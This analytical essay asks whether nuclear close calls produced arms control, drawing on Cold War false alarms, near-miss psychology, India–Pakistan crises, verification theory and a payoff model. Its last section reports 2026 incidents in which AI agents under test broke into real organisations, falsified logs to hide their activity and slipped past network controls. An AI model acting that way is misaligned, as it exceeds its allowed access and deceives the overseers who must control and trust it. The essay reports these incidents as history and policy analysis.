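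The alarms did lead to repairs. NORAD got a separate computer for testing, which it had previously been refused for lack of money. Engineers added alarms so that officers would check incoming warnings, and NORAD's commander had to judge that an attack was under way before anyone went beyond basic precautions. Some of this learning was quick, since no fighters took off in June. But the Americans made all these changes alone, and their war planning was moving away from restraint. By the autumn of 1979, planners had added an option to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. Odom objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to support it, according to the National Security Archive.

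Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks officials drew too much comfort from these episodes, blaming a chip or a tape for problems in the design of the whole system. A false alarm during a Soviet missile test, or at a moment of high tension, might have gone much worse. Brown could correctly reply that people had caught every error so far, so the disagreement is over how much that record proves.

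### A Soviet alarm that Americans did not hear about

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre received signals that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would be far larger, since five missiles would provoke retaliation without doing much damage to Soviet forces. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the sensors.

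Brookings seems to overstate Petrov's role when it says he "single-handedly" chose not to escalate. His judgement was sound, and it mattered, but his job was to report what the system showed. Other officers, and then the political leaders, would still have had to order a launch, and nobody can say how likely they were to do it.

The Soviet government kept the incident secret. It became widely known only in the 1990s, after Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, described it in his memoirs. Reagan therefore could not have had it in mind when he changed his tone in January 1984, and it is unclear how much Andropov was told. Soviet engineers worked on the system, and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork. Soviet diplomats could not have raised the incident in negotiations without telling the Americans that the new Soviet satellites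 could mistake sunlight for an attack. Two months after the incident, they walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe.

### Why a near-miss can feel like proof of safety

One possible explanation for officials' calm after such events is that people count a near-miss as a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this idea in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to judge a project manager who had skipped checks on a space mission to save time. The mission ended in success, a near-miss or failure, depending on the version of the scenario. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure, even though only luck separated the near-miss from the loss of the spacecraft.

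In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants operating an imaginary Mars rover to decide whether to drive through a dust storm. All of them saw the same information about the risk of wheel failure, but one group also read about earlier near-misses. In a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article with Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley gave figures for an experiment of this design. The chance of catastrophic wheel failure was 40 percent. About 75 percent of participants who had read that rovers had come through three earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

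The first group's response was partly reasonable. If the 40 percent estimate was right, a rover would survive three storms about 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so three escapes are mild evidence that the estimate was too high. But Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people had lowered their estimate of the probability, and found that they felt safer without necessarily doing so.

Whether a near-miss makes people more cautious depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risks after a near-miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near-misses, and notes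 that people can often see the same event either way. A related study of flood and hurricane decisions found that professional risk experts, like the public, did less to protect themselves, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

Evidence from outside these experiments is mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on farm safety in Ireland, cites some studies in which farmers became more cautious after a close call and others in which they became less cautious. A participant deciding about a rover is also in a very different position from a defence secretary, who has staff, rivals and a budget. Still, Brown's assurance to Carter about the 1980 alerts reads very much like a description of a resilient near-miss, and Brezhnev's letter about the November 1979 alarm like a description of a vulnerable one. After the Cuban missile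 crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had both written of a disaster that almost happened.

### The limits of 1972, without a new scare

In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that went further than those of 1963. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country to defend only two sites against missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

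The treaty was based on the idea that defences would encourage both sides to build more missiles. If one country could shoot down half of an incoming attack, the other would want twice as many warheads to do the same damage. Robert McNamara made this argument to Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967. Kosygin was unconvinced and regarded defences as a moral way to save lives. Two years later the two governments opened formal talks.

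Several things had changed by 1972. The Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers, so a freeze would no longer keep it behind, as one would have in 1964. Both governments had satellites that could count missile silos, and they promised not to interfere with each other's, so they avoided the old quarrel over inspectors. Missile defence was expensive and might not work, and in 1969 the US Senate had come within one vote of blocking the American system. Nixon had also visited Beijing in February 1972, and Soviet leaders did not want to be left out.

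Allison traces these agreements back to the Cuban crisis. This is partly plausible, because the crisis shaped the careers of officials of the later 1960s, and a lesson can outlast the leaders who learned it. But if a scare can produce limits ten years later under different leaders, it is very hard to find a case that would count against the theory. Parity, satellites and the cost of defences, rather than the memory of Cuba, explain why the agreements came in 1972.

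Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in Carter's government, distinguished two kinds of learning in *Nuclear Learning and U.S.-Soviet Security Regimes* (1987). In simple learning, a government finds better means to the same ends, while in complex learning it sees that its aims conflict and changes its priorities. The American repairs of 1979 and 1980 were simple learning, because the government still wanted fast warning and a fast response and bought better equipment to provide them. Accepting vulnerability to each other's missiles, as the American and Soviet governments did in 1972, looks more like complex learning.

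Nye's distinction is useful but hard to test. Soviet leaders may have come to believe McNamara's argument, or they may simply have wanted to stop an American system that was ahead of theirs. Either would have led them to sign the same treaty. Nye's account does explain how slow change can happen without a crisis, since people can learn from years of analysis and argument. It also suggests why a false alarm at a warning centre might teach a government only how to run the centre better.

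### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have had more crises than the superpowers and have responded to them less consistently. In the winter of 1986–87 India held a huge military exercise, Brasstacks, near the Pakistani border. Pakistan feared an invasion and moved its own forces forward. Neither country had declared a nuclear arsenal, but India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan was close to having a bomb. They agreed in February 1987 to pull their troops back.

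On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, including in 2002, when their armies were facing each other. As with the hotline, the idea predated the Brasstacks crisis, as the two leaders had announced it in December 1985. A 1991 agreement to give notice of large exercises near the border is much more clearly connected to Brasstacks, though another crisis had occurred in between.

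India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In February 1999 their prime ministers promised in Lahore to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents. But Pakistani troops were soon occupying heights on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and the two countries fought a limited war. In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and kept hundreds of thousands of troops mobilised for about ten months.

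This time several agreements followed. A ceasefire began in Kashmir in November 2003. The governments agreed in 2004 to set up a hotline between their foreign secretaries, in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 to report nuclear accidents that might affect the other. None of these agreements limited the number of weapons. By 2025 each country had roughly 170 to 180 warheads, several times as many as in 2002.

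The political scientist Michael Cohen explains this pattern by leaders' personal experience. In *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), he argues that leaders with new nuclear weapons are tempted to use them as cover for aggression, but grow more cautious if they come to fear that nuclear war is imminent. His main examples are Khrushchev, who threatened Berlin and sent missiles to Cuba before he sought agreements, and Pervez Musharraf, who planned the 1999 Kargil operation as Pakistan's army chief and later accepted a ceasefire as its president.

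Cohen's theory also explains some of the failures. Nixon slept through the decision of October 1973, and nobody woke Carter during the false alarm reported to Brzezinski. If the person in charge has to feel the fear, a false alarm that duty officers resolve in minutes will not produce restraint. Brzezinski's case is harder to explain, because he believed for some minutes that everyone was about to die, yet he remained a hard-liner. If the call came in November 1979, he helped shape the dismissive answer to Brezhnev within days of it. If it came in June 1980, that answer preceded his scare and is not evidence against the theory, and in either case he was an adviser rather than the president.

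Musharraf is a less certain example than Khrushchev because, after September 2001, the United States was pressing him to act against militant groups. That pressure gave him a reason to calm the border whether or not he had been frightened. The theory also implies that caution is lost when the leader who learned it leaves office, which makes it a weak basis for lasting restraint.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 went differently, and no new nuclear agreement followed in the months afterwards. Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan and suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the waters of the Indus. On 7 May it struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Four days of missile, drone and air attacks ended when the two armies' heads of operations spoke by telephone, so existing communications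 helped to stop the fighting. Both governments claimed success. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, said that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail" and had only paused its operations. In August Pakistan announced a new rocket force.

### What separates the cases

| Close call | Did both governments know? | How officials explained the escape | Later agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Yes | Compromise, just in time | Hotline and test ban, 1963 |
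| Middle East alert, 1973 | Yes | American firmness | None clearly linked |
| American false alarms, 1979–80 | Yes, within days | Human safeguards | None |
| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | No | Kept secret | None |
| India and Pakistan, 1986–87 | Yes | Troops pulled back by agreement | Non-attack pact, 1988; notice of exercises, 1991 |
| India and Pakistan, 2001–02 | Yes | Indian pressure, or American mediation | Ceasefire, hotline and notifications, 2003–07 |
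| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Yes | Each side's own strength | None in the following months |

A government cannot bargain over a danger it has never heard of. If only its rival knows, the rival can quietly fix its own systems, but proposing a joint remedy would mean revealing a weakness. That is enough to explain why Moscow and Washington did not discuss Petrov's alarm. But Brezhnev's letter to Carter shows that restraint does not necessarily follow even when both sides know. American officials believed their safeguards had worked, so they saw no reason to make concessions for more safety, and they treated the Soviet complaint as an attack on their competence.

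The crisis of 2001–02 fits this explanation least well. Many Indian officials thought that their mobilisation had forced concessions from Pakistan, yet agreements still followed. These were mostly promises to share information, which required little of either side, and governments may accept such terms without having been badly frightened.

Other differences between the cases could also explain the results. The Cuban crisis lasted for days and involved real missiles, while the false alarms were over in minutes, so leaders may have had less reason to respond. Timing also mattered. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan seven weeks after the alarm of November 1979, and Carter then asked the Senate to postpone its vote on a missile treaty that he and Brezhnev had already signed. Even a gracious reply to Brezhnev would probably not have led to an agreement that winter.

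## Which conditions made restraint possible?

In the winter of 1962–63, Kennedy and Khrushchev, both shaken by the Cuban missile crisis, failed to agree on a complete nuclear test ban. The next summer they agreed on a partial one. Nothing had frightened them further in between, but the partial ban was easier to check and restricted each side's military less. So danger alone did not determine whether rivals accepted a limit, and the other cases suggest the same.

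### Six conditions and thirteen cases

Six things may have made restraint possible. Both leaderships believed in the danger, and each knew the other did. Each side could check whether the other was complying. The limit did not restrict what each side valued most. Somebody had already drafted a proposal. The leaders could get their own armed forces and legislatures to accept the result. They also had a private channel to talk through.

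The table compares the main cases on these conditions. A dash means nobody proposed a limit, so there was nothing to check or spare. The entries are judgements, and many are unclear.

| Case | Outcome | Shared belief in the danger | Checkable | Spared what each valued most | Draft ready | Leaders could bind their side | Private channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Agreed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
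| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Agreed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile and missile-defence limits, 1972 | Agreed | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Agreed | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India–Pakistan non-attack pact, 1988 | Agreed | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| START I, 1991 | Agreed | Unclear | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
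| Complete test ban, 1962–63 | Failed | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Missile freeze, 1964 | Failed | Unclear | No | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| First INF talks, 1981–83 | Failed | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Middle East alert, 1973 | No limit proposed | Unclear | – | – | No | Unclear | Yes |
| American false alarms, 1979–80 | No limit proposed | No | – | – | No | Unclear | Yes |
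| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | No limit proposed | No | – | – | No | Unclear | Yes |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | No limit proposed | Unclear | – | – | No | Unclear | Yes |

In all six agreements, each side could check most or all of what the other had promised, and each kept what it cared about most. The three proposals that failed met neither condition. A private channel existed in nearly every case, including those that failed, so it cannot explain why some succeeded. Shared belief in the danger is clear in three of the agreements, but also in the case of the complete test ban, which failed.

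In every row of the table, the rivals either could both check compliance and spare the weapons being limited, or could do neither, so we can't tell which condition mattered more. Between the failed freeze of 1964 and the limits of 1972, satellites made inspectors unnecessary and the Soviet Union caught up in missiles. Either change could explain why Moscow agreed to the limits.

### A model with invented numbers

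A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how belief in a danger and the ability to check on a rival are connected. Two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 30. If both make the same choice, neither gets ahead.

Each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and each racer adds a probability *d* that one will happen. If *d* is 2 percent, each racer therefore lowers each side's average result by 20. The table gives the average result for one side.

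| Risk added by each racer (*d*) | Both restrain | It races alone | It restrains alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | +5 | −35 | −10 |
| 2% | 0 | −10 | −50 | −40 |
| 4% | 0 | −30 | −70 | −80 |

At 0.5 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does, because it adds only 5 in risk and either wins 10 or avoids a loss of 30. Both sides therefore race and end up at −10, although both would prefer 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 4 percent, restraint is always better, because racing adds 40 in risk and is never worth more than 30.

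At 2 percent, each side does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. Restraint is better if the rival shows restraint (0 rather than −10), and racing is better if the rival races (−40 rather than −50). This is an assurance problem, in which each side would restrain itself if it were confident that the other would too. With these numbers, a side must think its rival is more likely than not to show restraint. If *d* were 1.5 percent, it would need to be more than 75 percent sure.

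Now suppose that one side believes *d* is 2 percent, the other believes it is 0.5 percent, and each knows what the other thinks. The less worried side races anyway. The more worried side expects this, so it races too, despite its fear. Both also race if each believes 2 percent but wrongly thinks the other believes 0.5 percent. So it matters that each leadership knows what the other believes. After Cuba, Kennedy and Khrushchev told each other how frightened they had been. But when Brezhnev wrote to Carter about the false alarm of 1979, Washington replied that it saw no such danger.

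Better verification can make up for some of this disagreement about the danger. Suppose each side could detect a race early enough to respond, so that racing alone gained only 4 and restraint alone lost only 12, while the risk stayed the same. The more worried side would then restrain itself whatever its rival did, because racing would add 20 in risk and save it at most 12. Knowing this, the less worried side would have 4 to gain from racing and 5 to lose, so it would restrain itself too, even though the two sides still disagreed about the danger. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, assumes that states without effective verification face either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem with little trust. In both, a government has reason to race because it fears that its rival already is.

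The model simplifies by treating each government as a single person, though in 1963 Kennedy had to win the support of the Joint Chiefs. It also has the two sides choose only once, so neither can punish cheating or build a record of kept promises, as Osgood hoped they would. It ignores the expense of racing and allows only one kind of restraint, whereas real negotiators also argue over which limit to accept. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a tension, first identified by Thomas Schelling, between the benefits rivals would share from a deal and each side's wish for the best possible terms. It adds that both must be open to a deal in principle before the details of verification matter.

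A government may also want a limit because it expects to gain an advantage from it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. He finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once, as Nixon's government did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The model omits advantage, but advantage helps to explain the 1963 test ban, which McNamara supported partly because he thought it would preserve an American lead.

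### Monitoring that shows too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation for why states so often refuse to let rivals check their weapons, even though checking helps so much. It starts from the cost of weapons, which the numerical model ignores. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two rivals who could agree on the same balance of power with fewer weapons would both save money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat, but a state could calm that fear by letting its rival inspect.

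Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections reveal more than the number of weapons. A visit to a military base may also show how to attack it. In their formal model, one state can arm in secret and the other can respond with an arms build-up or a war. Monitoring has to be good enough to catch cheating before the cheater benefits, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. No agreement is possible if catching cheating requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow. In an appendix, they show that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

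One surprising result is that two states could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed only whether a state was keeping its promise, however much one of them stood to gain by cheating. The state doing the monitoring would notice a violation at once, so it would be no less prepared than if it had never signed. On this account, rivals don't need a shared danger to agree on limits, because the savings are enough of a reason.

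Between the world wars, the great powers found it easier to limit weapons they could monitor without inspectors. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships and needed no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. The powers reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, which would have needed inspections. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how few supplies Britain had, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Khrushchev later admitted to much the same fear.

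The United States and the Soviet Union at first failed to agree on inspections in the INF negotiations, but later succeeded. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet government refused, and American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would be able to see stealth technology and industrial processes. From 1986 the two countries worked on narrower inspections. The banned SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts developed a detector that could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. American inspectors could then check for the banned missile without learning the design of the permitted one.

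New equipment explains only part of the change. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders also decided that their generals had been resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Soviet factories were probably no less secret in 1987 than in 1983, but Gorbachev thought the secrets were worth less. The trade-off between openness and security therefore depends partly on who is judging it, and Coe and Vaynman's theory does not predict when a leader will judge it differently. Vaynman's later book may fill this gap. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the book argues that domestic political changes, including a new leader, can make arms control possible. This argument fits Gorbachev well but fits 1963 less well, since Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been in power during the earlier failures.

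States sometimes sign agreements they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no formal inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union went on developing them in secret until defectors exposed the programme. The United States rejected one proposal for verification because it might reveal companies' proprietary information. Without verification, however, a treaty may restrain only the countries that meant to comply anyway.

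Rivals can also strengthen verification over time. Baker notes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. The two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, where the stakes were higher. He finds no known major failure in the systems used for the INF Treaty and START I, although undetected violations would not appear in the record.

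### Experts who had the ideas ready

Most of the people who wrote the early drafts in nuclear arms control were American. In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler calls them an "epistemic community", a network of recognized authorities who share beliefs about how something works and want the same policy. Its members included strategists from RAND and physicists who had advised the government. They worked out most of their theory between about 1958 and 1960. A special issue of the journal *Daedalus* made it widely known in the autumn of 1960, and an expanded edition the next year sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies.

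Adler argues that these specialists mattered because nobody had ever fought a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had to rely on other people's theories about what one would be like. The specialists therefore helped persuade leaders of the danger and also proposed ways to deal with it. Many American officers found their ideas odd because they implied that, if it was dangerous for either side's missiles to be vulnerable, the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles or even defend its own cities.

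The ideas reached Moscow slowly, partly through meetings of scientists. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. That was three years before McNamara made his case to Kosygin and eight years before the 1972 treaty. A Soviet-American study group on disarmament began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years. In Adler's account, the American government chose the specialists' theory as its basis for negotiation, and the treaty developed from it.

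The Cuban missile crisis may have increased Soviet interest in these ideas. Adler cites RAND analysts who saw no interest in them among Soviet military planners in the early 1960s, and the scholar James Dougherty, who noticed some change after the crisis. This is thin evidence, because it shows only that the change followed the crisis. Adler also lists several other reasons for Moscow to sign in 1972, including fear of American technology, a wish to make its equality with the United States official, and a hope of saving money.

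Still, prepared ideas help explain why some warnings led to limits more easily than others. In 1963 diplomats already had a draft treaty. The scientists who warned of nuclear winter had a rough threshold for the number of warheads, but no treaty that either government could have signed. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, nobody seems to have had a joint remedy to offer.

### Which of them were necessary?

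The ability to check a rival's compliance looks necessary for any limit where the rival's cheating would seriously hurt a state. All the substantial limits in the table could be checked, and both the numerical model and Coe and Vaynman's theory give a reason for this. Governments can do without checking when cheating would do them little harm, as with the 1963 resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit, or when they want to make a cut anyway, as Bush did in September 1991.

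Exempting the capabilities each side values most looks almost as important. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, uses this point against arms control in general, mocking the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical. It also complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process, and the long official silence about radioactive leaks from Soviet tests fits that complaint. The record mostly supports the sceptics on critical capabilities, but the INF Treaty is a difficult case for them because Gorbachev gave up a newly deployed missile that his generals wanted to keep. A state's view of which capabilities are critical can change, and may change quickly under a new leader.

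Leaders must also be able to win their own side's support, at least if they want a treaty, but this is hard to judge separately from the outcome. The best evidence that Kennedy could bind the United States is the Senate's approval of the test ban, which came after he had made the agreement. A treaty must be drafted before it can be signed, but having a draft ready in advance is helpful rather than necessary. It can matter a great deal when the opportunity is as brief as it was in 1963.

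Shared belief in the danger is a helpful condition, but the naval treaties did not depend on it, and it is uncertain how much of it there was in 1972. An article on War on the Rocks, an American defence website, likewise finds from a wide range of cases that rivals have reached agreements in both tense and calmer periods. Shared belief probably matters most when checking is good but not perfect, because a government that fears catastrophe can then tolerate a small risk of being cheated. A private channel also helps because it lets leaders find out what their rivals believe, although they can use it to insult each other too.

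These conclusions rest on very little evidence. Six conditions that can each be present or absent allow 64 combinations, and the table has only 13 cases. Several of the cases are also not independent. The same two leaders agreed on the hotline and the test ban in the same summer, and Gorbachev signed both the INF Treaty and START I. Even if the cases were independent, luck could produce the pattern. If a third of all agreements between rivals went ahead without reliable checking, six agreements chosen at random would still all have reliable checking about 9 percent of the time.

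Hindsight further weakens the evidence. Anyone filling in such a table already knows which talks succeeded, and may be too quick to decide that a treaty "spared" whatever its signatories kept. If Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed at Reykjavik to limit missile defence, historians might now say that Reagan had never valued it highly.

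## Have the AI incidents of 2026 brought restraint between the United States and China?

The United States and China are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, because both governments expect it to bring economic and military power. In 2026, AI systems that American companies were testing or training broke into real computers several times. That September, the two governments agreed to set up a communications line for serious AI incidents (the incident channel). After a meeting in November, an American official said that the two countries' leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These steps amount to very little restraint, and it is unclear how much the break-ins contributed to them, because the governments had begun to discuss AI safety before the break-ins came to light.

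### Break-ins by AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task with little supervision, for example by writing and running code. Companies test how well their agents can hack, and they try to keep them off real networks during the tests. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, failed to do this in July 2026. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and falsified logs to hide their activity. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, thought its main purpose was to find out how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

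Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. Anthropic, a rival American company, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. One of those models produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

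None of these accounts describes injuries or physical damage, so the incidents hardly count as near-catastrophes. They showed that companies could lose control of their agents, and that more capable agents might do much more harm. Kennedy and Khrushchev spent days afraid that a war was about to start, whereas Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American and Chinese presidents, could only learn of these break-ins afterwards.

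News of the incidents came out slowly. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on the 20th, and detailed reports followed on 26 August. The public learned of Anthropic's earliest cases about three months after they happened. Both governments could read about the danger once these disclosures were made, whereas in 1983 Moscow kept its false alarm secret. But all the agents in these cases belonged to American companies. Chinese companies may have had fewer accidents or may have disclosed less, and Washington cannot easily tell which.

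### Companies that paused

The companies put limits on their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

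In late September OpenAI also paused other training and testing in which its most capable models had tools such as web access. Reports differ on whether the cause was the earlier probing of government websites or a new incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got past network controls. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

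Some executives wanted the whole industry to slow down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

Neither government had ordered these pauses, and the companies could end them when they chose, so the pauses were not restraint by a state. They were also weaker than the nuclear test moratorium of 1958. Neither the pauses nor the moratorium had inspectors, but in 1958 each government controlled all of its country's tests, so its promise covered everyone who might break it. OpenAI's pause did not bind Meta or any company in China.

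### From a conversation in May to a channel in September

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reports that the Chinese government's summary of the meeting echoed the American statement on this point.

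Trump raised AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and told reporters they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) attributes this largely to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had declined to release to the public in April because it was so good at finding security flaws. It had found them in every major operating system and web browser, and Amodei estimated that Chinese models could do the same within six to twelve months. The two leaders did not yet know about any of that year's break-ins, so their discussion was about what AI might do.

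According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters first reported on 21 July that an official dialogue was planned. OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only the day before, and officials had presumably begun planning the dialogue before then.

The incidents may still have made the talks more specific. In May a White House official wanted only to "open up a conversation" about AI. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York and said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other. He also said later talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, which is close to what happened in July.

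Trump was less enthusiastic. Before he met Xi at the White House on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. The Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) quotes him adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Xi said that AI should always remain under human control.

By 26 September, the United States and China had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the AI channel would help calm serious incidents but gave no start date. The announcement also left open which incidents would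 justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's Greek report, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent set out his aims for the next meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but said nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

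Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

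Bessent described the agreement's scope in two different ways. He first spoke of "any" military decision, which could include the choice of a target for a single drone. He then said AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", which would allow it to act alone in minor ones. It is also unclear what a human would have to do to be "involved". An officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds is involved, but may not be exercising much judgement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

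At a press conference on the same day, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. The change was limited, though. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

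The break-ins may be one reason Trump changed his tone between September and November. But his party had also just lost control of Congress in an election in which voters from both parties opposed the unlimited building of data centres, and a series of technical outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He might have wanted to sound more careful about AI even without the break-ins.

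It is unclear whether officials held the talks planned for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Reuters expects them to discuss tariffs and their trade truce. Infobae's *Agenda de Sheinbaum en Miami* (2026) gives the summit's theme as growth through deregulation, plentiful energy and innovation, which does not suggest that limits on AI are a priority for the hosts.

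### American and Chinese accounts

Both governments confirmed the September agreements but describe the talks and their purpose differently. The Chinese account below comes from four reports of official statements. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) covers the September talks, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* covers the foreign ministry's list of results. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* covers Bessent's plans as well as Chinese statements, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) covers the meeting in Shenzhen.

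| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | Artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue |
| September agreements | Dialogue on risks and benefits; incident channel | The same |
| Dangers | Uncontrollable agents; cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups | Misuse and abuse of AI; loss of human control |
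| International rules | "Joint guardrails", with no details | Rules that apply worldwide, with a central role for the United Nations |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions | AI to remain "under human control" |

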